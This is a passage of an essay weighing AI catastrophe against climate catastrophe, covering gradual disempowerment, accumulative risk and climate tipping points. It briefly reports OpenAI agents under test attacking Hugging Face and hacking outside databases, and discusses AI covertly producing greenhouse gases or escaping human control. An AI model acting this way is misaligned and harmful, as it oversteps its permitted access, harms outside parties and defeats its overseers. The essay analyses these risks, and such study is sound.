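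The fact that AI has caused few or no deaths doesn't show that it couldn't kill everyone, just as the many deaths from climate change don't show that climate change could. The harm Stokes describes is a strong reason to help people who are suffering now, whichever danger is more likely to end humanity.

Death tolls can also miss the damage that matters most to Kemp's argument. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *I [don’t] see dead people*, points out that mortality in the United States fell for almost every age group during the Great Depression of 1930 to 1933, despite hunger and mass unemployment. A society can therefore become poorer and more miserable while its death rate falls. To learn whether warming is reducing the ability to respond, researchers would need to track things like food reserves, public debt and cooperation between states.

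Present harm weakens Gardiner's argument, since people who are already suffering from warming have a selfish reason to act. Aronoff (2026), in *Climate Politics Must Reckon with a Climate That Is Already Deadly*, argues that politics can no longer rest on avoiding a looming crisis. But visible harm is likely to speed up adaptation more than emission cuts. A city that installs cooling before next summer protects its own residents that summer. If it cuts its emissions instead, most of the benefit goes to other places and later decades, as Gardiner describes.

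Breakthrough Journal, which favours more spending on adaptation, argues that this is happening in Europe. It compares the 2026 toll with the 70,000 or more excess deaths in the 2003 heatwave, which was shorter, had cooler nights and struck a younger population. The comparison is encouraging, although the 2026 count will probably rise and two summers are too few to show a trend. Europe is also rich, and poorer countries may see the danger just as clearly but lack the money to respond.

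### What continued failure would require

People who rank AI far above climate change can accept much of this. Missed chances would mean more warming and more deaths, and *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* itself predicts that climate change will probably kill many millions of people. But warming would cause extinction only if people kept failing to act after the harm had become obvious and severe. Reasons for ignoring a distant danger don't explain why people would ignore failed harvests in their own country.

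They would also have to fail everywhere, since a few surviving communities would be enough to prevent extinction. Those communities wouldn't need the worldwide cooperation that cutting emissions requires, and they wouldn't face Gardiner's problem, because people who store food or move to cooler land get the benefits themselves.

The historical collapses that Kemp describes fit this reply fairly well. Droughts and small changes in climate seem to have contributed to the fall of dozens of kingdoms and empires, but people survived. The precedent is limited because none of those societies faced several degrees of global warming or had nuclear weapons.

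Kemp's own extinction scenario shows how the reply might fail. In 2075, with warming at 4°C, a huge hurricane hits New York and NATO begins cooling the planet with reflective particles. The decision inflames international tensions, and a nuclear war disables the cooling system. A few billion survivors face a termination shock of 4.5°C within decades, along with new pandemics and a modified smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory. They can't rebuild the cooling system, partly because the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone, and the last of them eventually dies in New Zealand.

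Kemp calls the story speculative, and it depends on a long run of bad luck and bad decisions. It is still a reasonable challenge, because the people in it respond to the harm, and their response helps to start a war. By then the warming has been under way for more than a century, but the survivors have only decades to adapt to the worst of it, with most of their industry gone.

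## The view that an AI catastrophe could also be gradual

In Kemp's scenario, slow warming ends in a fast disaster. An AI catastrophe could instead be gradual, despite AI's reputation for speed. Some researchers doubt that AI would go from manageable to uncontrollable within months, but they disagree about whether slower change would make it safer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread through society over decades, which leaves time to find and fix what goes wrong. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and a group led by Jan Kulveit think that even if AI spread slowly, it could cause a permanent catastrophe through the buildup of many small changes that few people have a strong reason to stop.

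### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool whose effects people and institutions will shape, and that it is a mistake to treat it like a new species. Their use of "normal" allows for large changes, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

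The argument depends on separating four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of writing. Innovation, or application, turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows. Diffusion can require changes in how firms work, in the law and in social norms.

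Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A model that does well in tests may still make a poor product. Narayanan said in an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly that the speed of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and organisations can work out new business models.

Suppose a laboratory invents a model in 2027 that plans cancer treatment as well as a specialist does. A company might need three years to build a product that works with hospital records and satisfies regulators. Hospitals might need another fifteen to retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Patients would then feel most of the effects in the 2040s, even though the invention itself was quick.

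Many people can use AI without using it much. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The data are from 2024, so they don't measure how much people depend on newer systems, but they show why the number of users is a poor measure of how far AI has changed an economy.

Narayanan thinks the outside world also limits how fast AI itself can improve. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the examples are self-driving cars and systems that book travel. Developers have to wait for these systems to fail in real conditions to learn from their failures, and many people don't want to be test subjects. Cotra wonders whether systems could escape this limit by learning in simulations and applying the skills elsewhere. The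 two disagree mainly about how well such skills would transfer.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that every stage of AI development and adoption is gradual, society will have many chances to fix problems. A regulator can reject a product, a hospital can stop using it, and others can learn from the hospital's mistake. AI would then resemble climate change in leaving time to respond, and anyone who lowers their estimate of the risk of climate catastrophe because warming is slow should lower their estimate for AI for the same reason.

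### Resilience and the lessons of climate debates

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for AI's dangers mainly through resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. In May 2026, they argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the alternative, nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous systems out of the wrong hands, would be costly and brittle. Nonproliferation has worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rival states can match the best systems within months.

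They are especially wary of what they call extraordinary interventions. These tend to restrict an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm, burden companies for what other people might do with their products, and bypass normal lawmaking. They don't reject every restriction. They think voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they consider limits on chip exports a modest measure.

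In climate terms, resilience is closer to building flood defences than to cutting emissions. It also depends on governments using their time well, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. They attribute this partly to "sclerosis in the federal government" in the United States, and warn that policymakers who neglect resilience may have to take harsher and less effective measures later.

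In a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers apply lessons from environmental debates to AI. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real dangers, including climate change, from predictions of apocalypse. They have learned to examine how a disaster would actually happen and what assumptions lie behind precise-looking figures. They argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that useful remedies are closer at hand. They accept that governments or criminals could do terrible damage with AI, but think the debate pays too much attention to extinction.

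This experience is a good reason to distrust vague stories of doom. It is weaker evidence about any particular danger, because if a past prediction of extinction had come true, no one would be alive to observe it.

One of their examples involves both risks. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing huge amounts of extremely potent greenhouse gases. The essay objects that an AI able to take over that much industry in secret could presumably also build more warheads. This is a fair complaint about consistency, but RAND may have underrated the nuclear route rather than overrated the gases. Halstead also relies on the limited amount of fossil fuel left, which wouldn't constrain manufactured gases.

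The essay adds that every well-known case of AI misbehaviour involved systems under test, often with safeguards switched off. But it also reports that in one of these cases, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and hacked into outside databases. A test can therefore do harm outside the laboratory, before anyone has adopted the product.

### What slow adoption leaves unprotected

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. If a laboratory builds a model in 2027 that can find weaknesses in power grids, criminals who get hold of it could use it that year. The eighteen years the cancer model needs to change hospitals would give grid operators no extra time. Protection against attack depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the new ability, and defenders often work in the large organisations that are slow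 to change.

A company that uses AI to improve its own AI doesn't have to wait for customers to adopt it. If this worked well enough, capabilities could rise steeply inside a few laboratories while most hospitals and law firms carried on much as before. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts AI development, disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. The group expects a profound jump in capabilities to begin in two to ten years. That forecast depends on models and measurements of capability growth, but slow adoption alone can't refute it.

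Slow adoption could even give people less warning. If people judged AI by its effects on their own work, they might see little change for years while the systems in laboratories became much more powerful.

Kapoor and Narayanan see evidence that capabilities are advancing. In another May 2026 article, written with three colleagues, they examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. They criticised Google for withholding the code and the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines, but accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help.

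The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she thinks gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. The same objection applies to the discount for time, because twenty slow years would be poor preparation if, as Yudkowsky fears, their lessons didn't carry over to stronger systems.

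The case for treating AI like climate change is strong for dangers that grow with use, such as mass unemployment. It is much weaker for an attack or an escape from human control, since either could begin with a single system. Most sudden extinction scenarios involve one of these two dangers, so slow adoption is little reason to lower the risk estimates based on them.

### A slow build-up to a sudden collapse

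Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a mistaken goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock that it could once have survived causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

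She cites Ord as an example of the decisive view because he describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, not a combination of events that are bad in total. Taken literally, his definition would exclude slow erosion from his 1 in 10 estimate for AI, unless some moment in the erosion counted as the point of failure.

Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked images and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people trust one another too little to restore order. Governments can't coordinate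 a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The build-up takes around fifteen years, but the collapse could take weeks. Almost all the useful time to respond therefore comes before the blackout, when each problem seems to be a matter for a different regulator. Kasirzadeh proposes separate bodies to monitor each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks across the whole banking system. Their hardest task would be recognising the threshold, because nobody knows how much unemployment or mistrust would leave a society unable to survive a blackout.

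Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described a simpler version to Harlan in September 2026, in which people automate more and more processes until a whole system runs without them, and then something goes wrong. Here too the exposure grows slowly and the failure may be sudden. For example, a port that replaces its last crane operators becomes slightly more efficient but slightly less able to unload food by hand, and nobody would notice the loss until the software failed. Baum also told Harlan that people come to regard gradual changes as normal. He was talking about climate change, but the same could happen with automation.

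The weak point in Kasirzadeh's scenario is the last step, from collapse to existential catastrophe. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without extinction or permanent ruin, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread and disruption of COVID-19 showed. That connectedness makes a worldwide collapse plausible, but it doesn't explain why the survivors would all die or why their descendants could never rebuild.

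### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a final shock or an AI system that seeks power. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People control these systems partly through deliberate choices, such as voting or boycotting a company. They also have some control because the systems depend on human work and thought, and so can't neglect people too badly without harming themselves. If AI takes over the work, the control that comes from this dependence disappears, and deliberate choices become less effective.

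In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If machines did nearly all the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages. Unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale, companies would have less reason to make what people need and more reason to serve other companies and AI systems.

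States also need people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. It could also use automated police and soldiers, which would fire on a crowd if ordered to.

The argument about culture rests on a comparison with evolution. An idea that ruins the people who hold it usually spreads poorly, because those people have to pass it on. If AI systems wrote, selected and circulated most ideas, an idea could do far more damage to people and still spread widely.

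Each of these systems could protect people from changes in the others, but the protection can backfire. Suppose a government responds to mass unemployment by paying everyone an income. People can now buy food, but they have less political power because they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money lobbying for more of it.

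Humans could gradually lose power to AI without anyone choosing that outcome. A firm hands its purchasing decisions to AI because its competitors have done so and cut their prices. A ministry automates benefit payments because the machines make fewer mistakes, and a lonely person prefers a companion who is always patient. Anyone who refuses bears the disadvantages alone, and one refusal does very little to preserve human control overall.

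The usual signs of trouble might also be misleading, since economic output could grow quickly while crime fell and public services improved. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. A worker who judged AI by her pay would have good reason to support it until shortly before the collapse.

A gradual AI catastrophe could be harder to correct than climate change. As the climate warms, people notice the harm in hotter summers and can still use their votes, taxes and labour to demand a response. In gradual disempowerment, people lose that leverage as the harm grows. Suppose taxes on wages provide 80% of a government's revenue today and 10% in thirty years. A general strike today would threaten most of the budget, but few people would see a need for one. In thirty years many might want to strike,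 but they would threaten so little of the budget that the government could ignore them.

In Gardiner's account of delay, each generation leaves the damage to people who aren't born yet. A gradual AI catastrophe is more hopeful in one respect, because many of the people who benefit from early automation would live to suffer from its later stages, so they have a selfish reason to stop it. To act on that reason, they would have to recognise the danger while they still had some power.

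### Whether people would go along with it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would recognise a gradual catastrophe. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group mainly describe feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as onlookers. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than those workers were.

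Jedlička also thinks people might react before the most powerful systems exist. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence, and he suggests that such a break could slow or prevent the technology. If he is right, a gradual danger could still reach a moment that prompts people to act.

Jedlička's historical examples are less reassuring than his general point. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and power looms spread anyway. His more successful example is the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on AI. The writers had power because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power. Jedlička's mechanisms therefore seem most likely to work early. He also admits that suppressed unrest could strengthen the existing order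 for decades.

His stronger objection is that countries differ. The European Union traditionally protects workers, and China's government tightly controls companies, so AI may not spread in the same way everywhere. The disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be global and permanent, so a few countries that kept people in charge would prevent it. But Kulveit and colleagues expect such countries to lose ground to rivals that hand more decisions to AI. The argument depends more on whether these countries could survive that competition than on whether some people would protest.

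People could lose all power without going extinct. Kulveit and colleagues allow for a milder outcome in which people stay rich but no longer decide anything important, which could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died from it. In their harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar path from lost jobs to people who can't meet their basic needs.

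A gradual AI catastrophe would kill everyone only if governments and charities failed everywhere and nobody could still grow their own food. Those conditions would be hard to meet, as they would be for warming. But remote communities may be less safe from AI than from heat, because warming leaves cool land habitable, whereas machines could take that land for power stations. A slow AI catastrophe could therefore be more dangerous than an equally slow climate catastrophe.

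Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track the loss of human influence, for example by measuring the share of income that goes to workers and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. Workers' share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a long decline would be hard to miss. Such a decline could give decades of warning, but governments would need to agree in advance on what to do if the share fell to, say, 40%. If they waited until then to negotiate, workers would have much less power to demand a response.

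## How fast severe warming unfolds and when it can no longer be reversed

Slow warming helps people only if they can still change the outcome while the harm builds up. Climate scientists have estimated how long the harm takes to develop and when it becomes unavoidable, for the warming itself and for the parts of the climate system it could destabilise.

### What a decade of delay costs

The warming caused by carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount people have emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes, and it makes little difference whether people emit them over fifty years or two hundred. The relationship holds because opposing effects roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans absorb a smaller share of both carbon and heat as they warm and take up carbon.

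The relationship makes it possible to estimate how much delay adds to warming. Burning fossil fuels emits about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so ten more years at that rate would add about 0.17°C. (Deforestation and other greenhouse gases would add more.) If governments reviewed their climate policies every five years and did nothing each time, each failure would add about 0.08°C. Twenty failures in a row would add about 1.7°C, raising warming since before industrialisation from today's 1.4°C to about 3.1°C.

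In this calculation, cutting emissions helps no matter how late it starts. A society that starts late ends up hotter, but each tonne of emissions it avoids still prevents about as much warming as it would have earlier.

### When emissions reach zero

If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, its concentration in the air would fall, because oceans and plants keep removing it. Many people believe instead that past emissions have already committed the world to a lot more warming. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) traces this belief partly to a figure in the IPCC's 2007 report. The figure showed how much warming would follow if the concentration of greenhouse gases stayed constant, but people would have to keep emitting carbon dioxide to hold its concentration steady.

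The zero-emissions commitment is the change in global temperature after net carbon dioxide emissions stop. MacDougall and colleagues estimated it by comparing 18 climate models in the same experiment. In each model, emissions continued until they totalled a trillion tonnes of carbon, or about 3.7 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and then dropped to zero. The researchers compared the temperature at that point with the temperature around fifty years later.

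In the model simulations, the world cooled by an average of 0.07°C in the fifty years after emissions stopped, with results ranging from 0.36°C of cooling to 0.29°C of warming. If emissions stopped when the world was 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, warming fifty years later would be 1.93°C based on the average result, and between 1.64°C and 2.29°C based on the full range.

After emissions stop, the deep ocean continues to warm and takes in less heat as it does, which leaves more to warm the air. But the oceans and plants also keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which has a cooling effect. The balance between these effects varies across models, and in some, warming continues for decades or even millennia. In an earlier simulation with one of these models, emissions stopped at 2°C and the world cooled for several decades, but then warmed again and ended up 0.5°C hotter after a thousand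 years.

The experiment was also limited to carbon dioxide. Burning fossil fuels produces particles that reflect sunlight, and these would disappear quickly if the burning stopped. The world would therefore warm at first, then cool gradually as methane and other short-lived gases broke down.

Still, the result supports the view that people can correct their mistakes. Warming would roughly stop when emissions did, so most of the delay would come from society rather than the climate. MacDougall and colleagues distinguish the warming that past emissions will cause from the warming that existing power stations and other equipment will cause if people keep using them. People can reduce the second by retiring the equipment early.

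But stopping the warming doesn't reverse it. Carbon dioxide levels would fall over centuries to millennia, but the oceans would also absorb heat more slowly, which would cancel out most of the resulting cooling. To bring the temperature down sooner, people would have to take carbon dioxide out of the air. If removing a tonne cools the world as much as emitting a tonne warms it, cooling the world by 0.1°C would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes, or six years of current fossil fuel emissions. Kemp thinks large-scale removal within decades would take a "herculean effort" and is unlikely.

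The temperature itself has no single point of no return. People can still prevent further warming, but each year's warming becomes irreversible almost as soon as they cause it.

### Thresholds and durations

Climate tipping points can create points of no return, because the changes they set off may continue after warming stops. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) used evidence from the distant past, recent observations and models to estimate the threshold and duration of 16 such changes. *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025) updated the assessment. The table gives the best estimates for the changes researchers discuss most, with ranges in brackets. Thresholds are in degrees of warming above pre-industrial temperatures.

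| Change | Threshold in 2022 | Duration | 2025 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | Range now 0.8–3.4°C |
| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | 1.0°C may be too high for a safe limit; 0.5°C suggested |
| Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years (15–300) | Possible even at current warming; likelihood uncertain |
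| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years (50–200) | Lower end now 1.5°C, especially with deforestation |
| Die-off of tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | 10 years | 1.2°C (1.0–1.5) |
| Abrupt thaw of frozen northern soils (permafrost) | 1.5°C (1.0–2.3) | 200 years (100–300) | Regional tipping; no single global threshold |
| Collapse of northern permafrost | 4.0°C (3.0–6.0) | 50 years (10–300) | No single global threshold |

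At 1.4°C of warming, the world has already passed the central estimate of the threshold for coral reefs and is close to those for both ice sheets, though the ranges are wide. Armstrong McKay and colleagues have high confidence in their thresholds for the ice sheets, which take millennia to collapse, but low confidence in those for the Atlantic circulation and the collapse of permafrost, which could take a few decades. People might therefore get less reliable warning of these faster changes, which would also leave them less time to react.

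None of the changes in the table would make the planet much hotter by itself. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet would warm the planet by about 0.05°C, losing Greenland's by about 0.13°C, losing the whole Amazon forest by about 0.2°C and a collapse of permafrost by 0.2°C to 0.4°C. If the Atlantic circulation failed, the world would cool by about 0.5°C on average. Most of the harm would come from higher seas, changed rainfall and regional heat or cold.

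The changes could also set one another off. Thawing permafrost releases greenhouse gases, which melt more Arctic sea ice, and the darker ocean then absorbs more sunlight and thaws more permafrost. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025) says that most of the interactions scientists have assessed are destabilising, and that the Atlantic circulation features in nearly half of them. Kemp cites the possibility that fairly little warming could put the planet on course for much higher temperatures, which some scientists call "Hothouse Earth". But Abrams and colleagues note that the previous report, from 2023, found little direct evidence of one tipping point setting off another. A chain that included the ice sheets would also be slow, because they would take centuries to melt.

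### Losing an ice sheet before it melts

Ice sheets show most clearly how long after the point of no return harm can occur. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, which in places slopes downward towards the interior. The grounding line is where the ice lifts off the ground and begins to float. If warm water pushes this line back down the slope, the line reaches thicker ice, so more ice flows into the sea and the line retreats further. The retreat then continues by itself until the line reaches a stable place, often where the ground rises again.

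In 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues reported that the grounding line of Thwaites Glacier was about 30 kilometres from a ridge under the ice and retreating by about 1 kilometre a year. At that pace, it would reach the ridge in about 30 years. They thought the glacier's eventual collapse might already be inevitable and that its loss could destabilise much of the ice sheet. Researchers still disagree about whether this part of Antarctica has passed its tipping point. Abrams and colleagues cite one modelling study that suggests it may have and another that found it hasn't.

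A full collapse would raise the seas by 3 to 5 metres, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues think it would take at least 500 years, which means at most about 1 metre a century. Halstead's figure of 5 metres in 100 years is five times as fast. More recent work suggests that a collapse might take less than 500 years. In a comparison of 16 ice models, the highest projection under high emissions was a rise of 4.4 metres by 2300, with the seas rising rapidly after 2100. If nearly all of that rise came after 2100, the rate would be about 2 metres a century.

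As the surface of Greenland's ice sheet melts, it sinks to a lower altitude, where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. Once the surface is low enough, the ice sheet will disappear even if global warming stops or reverses. Losing all of it would raise sea levels by about 7 metres. Stronger warming would make this happen faster, and the rise would average 7 centimetres a century if the melting took 10,000 years, or 70 centimetres a century if it took 1,000.

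Some of Greenland's ice loss would be permanent on any timescale that matters to people. In one model that Abrams and colleagues describe, once southern Greenland has lost enough ice to raise the seas by 0.4 metres, regrowing the ice sheet would take tens of thousands of years and require greenhouse gas concentrations below pre-industrial levels. This result isn't settled, because in another model, which simulated the ice and the atmosphere together, there was no threshold for a complete collapse, although some of the loss was still irreversible.

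The case for ranking AI far above climate change assumes that people will have chances to correct course on climate before the point of no return. This could be false for the ice sheets. One generation could determine where coastlines lie for the next ten thousand years before the sea had risen by a metre, and later generations would be unable to reverse it.

People could still adapt after an ice sheet passed its point of no return, because they can move inland faster than the sea rises. Even at 2 metres a century, a coastal city would have several decades to build defences or relocate. Losing the world's great ports would be a huge and permanent injustice to the people who live in them, but sea-level rise is very unlikely to cause extinction because it happens so slowly.

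### Crossing a threshold and coming back

People can sometimes still prevent a change in the climate system after the temperature crosses the threshold for it. Scientists call a temporary rise above a temperature limit an overshoot. Abrams and colleagues explain that a slow part of the climate system may survive an overshoot if the temperature returns below the threshold soon enough. If the change is already complete, cooling back to the threshold won't undo it.

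Suppose an ice sheet loses 0.05% of its ice each year while the world is too warm, and can't recover after losing 10%. An overshoot of 50 years would remove 2.5% of the ice, so the ice sheet could still recover. An overshoot of 200 years would reach the 10% limit. If higher temperatures doubled the rate of melting, the ice sheet would reach that limit in 100 years. A coral reef that dies within ten years would be lost in every case.

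Real ice sheets don't melt at a steady rate, and nobody knows exactly how much ice they can lose and still recover. But the example shows that slow onset can give people time to reverse the cause before the damage becomes permanent, which is a separate benefit from having time to adapt. Fast changes don't allow this. Abrams and colleagues warn that a monsoon could collapse too quickly for people to prevent it or adapt.

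An overshoot is difficult to end because the temperature stays roughly constant after emissions stop. A world that overshot its temperature target by 0.3°C could remain that far above it for centuries unless people removed about 670 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Abrams and colleagues describe the technology for doing this at scale as hypothetical. A plan to overshoot and return therefore depends on removing carbon dioxide at a speed that nobody has shown to be possible.

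Relying on overshoot increases the risk of reaching further tipping points, according to *New report confirms world reaches first climate tipping point* (2025), a summary by the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO. The University of Exeter, which led the underlying report, says that countries must minimise overshoot and that extensive coral reefs will disappear unless global warming reverses, although small refuges may survive.

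Even avoiding overshoot might not save the reefs. The Planetary Security Initiative's *Report by the University of Exeter, Global Tipping Points October 2025* (2025) summarises the finding that reefs would almost certainly stop functioning as ecosystems if warming settled at 1.5°C. The bleaching event that began in 2023, in which overheated corals expelled the algae that feed them, harmed more than 80% of the world's reefs. Some researchers think projections of coral loss are too pessimistic. In laboratory tests, many species had enough inherited variation to adapt to the warming allowed by the 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C. But the tests left out the pollution and overfishing that reefs also face.

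The decline of reefs is a rare example of a fast climate change that is happening now. Nearly a billion people depend on reefs, so losing them could cause great hardship, but it couldn't kill people who get their food elsewhere.

### Whether the climate has a fast scenario

Warming generally takes decades to centuries to do its worst damage to ice sheets and forests, but some parts of the climate could change faster. In parts of the North Atlantic, cold, dense surface water sinks and helps drive the ocean's currents. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that this sinking could stop in the seas south and west of Greenland within about ten years once warming reaches about 1.8°C. This would cool the surrounding region by around 3°C, with much smaller effects on the rest of the world.

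Global warming could also be unusually fast without any tipping point. Kemp cites Wagner and Weitzman's estimate that if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, there would be about a 10% chance of more than 6°C of warming, although he says newer research would lower the figure slightly. He adds that this much warming by the end of the century would be about ten times as fast as the warming in the End-Permian extinction 250 million years ago, the worst mass extinction known. This is a good reason to fear for other species, but people can protect themselves in ways no species could then, such as storing food, heating and cooling buildings, and moving crops between continents.

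To cause extinction quickly, a climate change would have to be both sudden and severe almost everywhere. Three candidates come up most often.

The **Atlantic overturning circulation** is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north. The water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and draws more water after it. Warming and fresh water from rain and melting ice make the surface water lighter, so it sinks less. The currents then carry less salt north, which makes the water there even lighter.

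A collapse would take about 50 years, with a range of 15 to 300. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that it would cool the worst-affected regions by 4°C to 10°C. If the cooling took 50 years, those regions would cool by 0.8°C to 2°C a decade, while the world as a whole is warming by 0.2°C to 0.3°C a decade. Monsoons in Africa and Asia would weaken, and the Sahel and parts of the Amazon would become drier.

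Scientists disagree about how likely the circulation is to collapse. Most models project a gradual decline, and only a few runs of two older models showed a collapse at low levels of warming. But the IPCC considers many models unrealistically stable, and the models often leave out meltwater from Greenland. Abrams and colleagues report that in newer simulations, some models show a very weak circulation even under intermediate emissions. They also say the circulation seems sensitive to the rate of warming as well as the amount, so rapid warming could shut it down below the usual temperature threshold.

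A system close to tipping usually takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so some researchers look for slower recovery as an early warning. A few studies have found signs of this in the Atlantic circulation that could mean a collapse begins within decades, but other researchers doubt that such signs can give a date. Some reconstructions suggest that the circulation has already weakened by about 15% in fifty years, though the IPCC had low confidence in the historical trend.

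For Europe, Abrams and colleagues list consequences including failed crops in Britain, higher heating demand, more than £200 billion in adaptation costs and dependence on American farms. Together with failed monsoons, these could mean famine for very large numbers of people. Losing this circulation could not plausibly cause extinction directly, because the damage would be uneven and some places would stay productive. The writers Kemp cites on extinction base their arguments on total warming instead.

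Very high concentrations of carbon dioxide may break up stratocumulus, the low, flat clouds that cover large areas of ocean and reflect sunlight. These clouds last because their tops lose heat to the sky, and the cooled air sinks and stirs up moisture from the sea. With that much carbon dioxide in the air, the tops can't lose heat as easily.

This is the most extreme of the candidates. The 8°C would come on top of the warming from the carbon dioxide itself. The threshold of 1,200 parts per million is about two doublings from the pre-industrial level. If each doubling causes about 3°C of warming in the long run, the carbon dioxide would add about 6°C, for a total of around 14°C. If the last 8°C arrived in twenty years, the world would warm by 4°C a decade, at least thirteen times the current rate.

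The concentration of carbon dioxide is now around 425 parts per million and rising by about 3 a year. At that pace, it would take more than 250 years to reach the threshold. Kemp says it could come close by the end of this century, which would require emissions near the top of the range that scientists study. He has doubts about RCP8.5, the best-known such scenario, but cites a study of economic growth that found a greater than 35% chance that emissions would exceed it. That figure depends on long-run forecasts of growth and energy use. Emissions that high would also require people to keep choosing fossil fuels for decades after cheaper alternatives became available.

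The physics is also in dispute. Kemp himself calls the best-known model basic, but notes that other studies have also found strong cloud feedbacks. Armstrong McKay and colleagues classed the break-up of these clouds as an uncertain tipping point because the evidence was limited. Abrams and colleagues have medium confidence that tropical clouds and circulation don't have a tipping point, though this category includes more than the clouds in the model.

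If the clouds did break up, some writers think people might not survive. In *Our Final Warning*, the environmental writer Mark Lynas argues that 4°C of warming could threaten global collapse and that 5°C to 6°C or more could lead to human extinction. The journalist David Wallace-Wells guesses in *The Uninhabitable Earth* that people will survive any foreseeable amount of warming. Kemp thinks nobody has yet made a comprehensive scientific assessment, and he notes that scientists who call warming an "existential threat" rarely explain how it would lead to mass death. A jump of 8°C in twenty years would also undermine Halstead's case for adaptation, which relies on decades of improvements in farming. But people could prevent the jump at any time during the century or more before the threshold.

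Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow if a long cooling programme stopped. Its physics is much less controversial. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles cooled the Earth by about 0.6°C for around 15 months, and the effect then faded. Most of the warming that the programme had hidden would likewise return within years. If 3°C returned in ten years, the world would warm at least ten times as fast as it is warming today.

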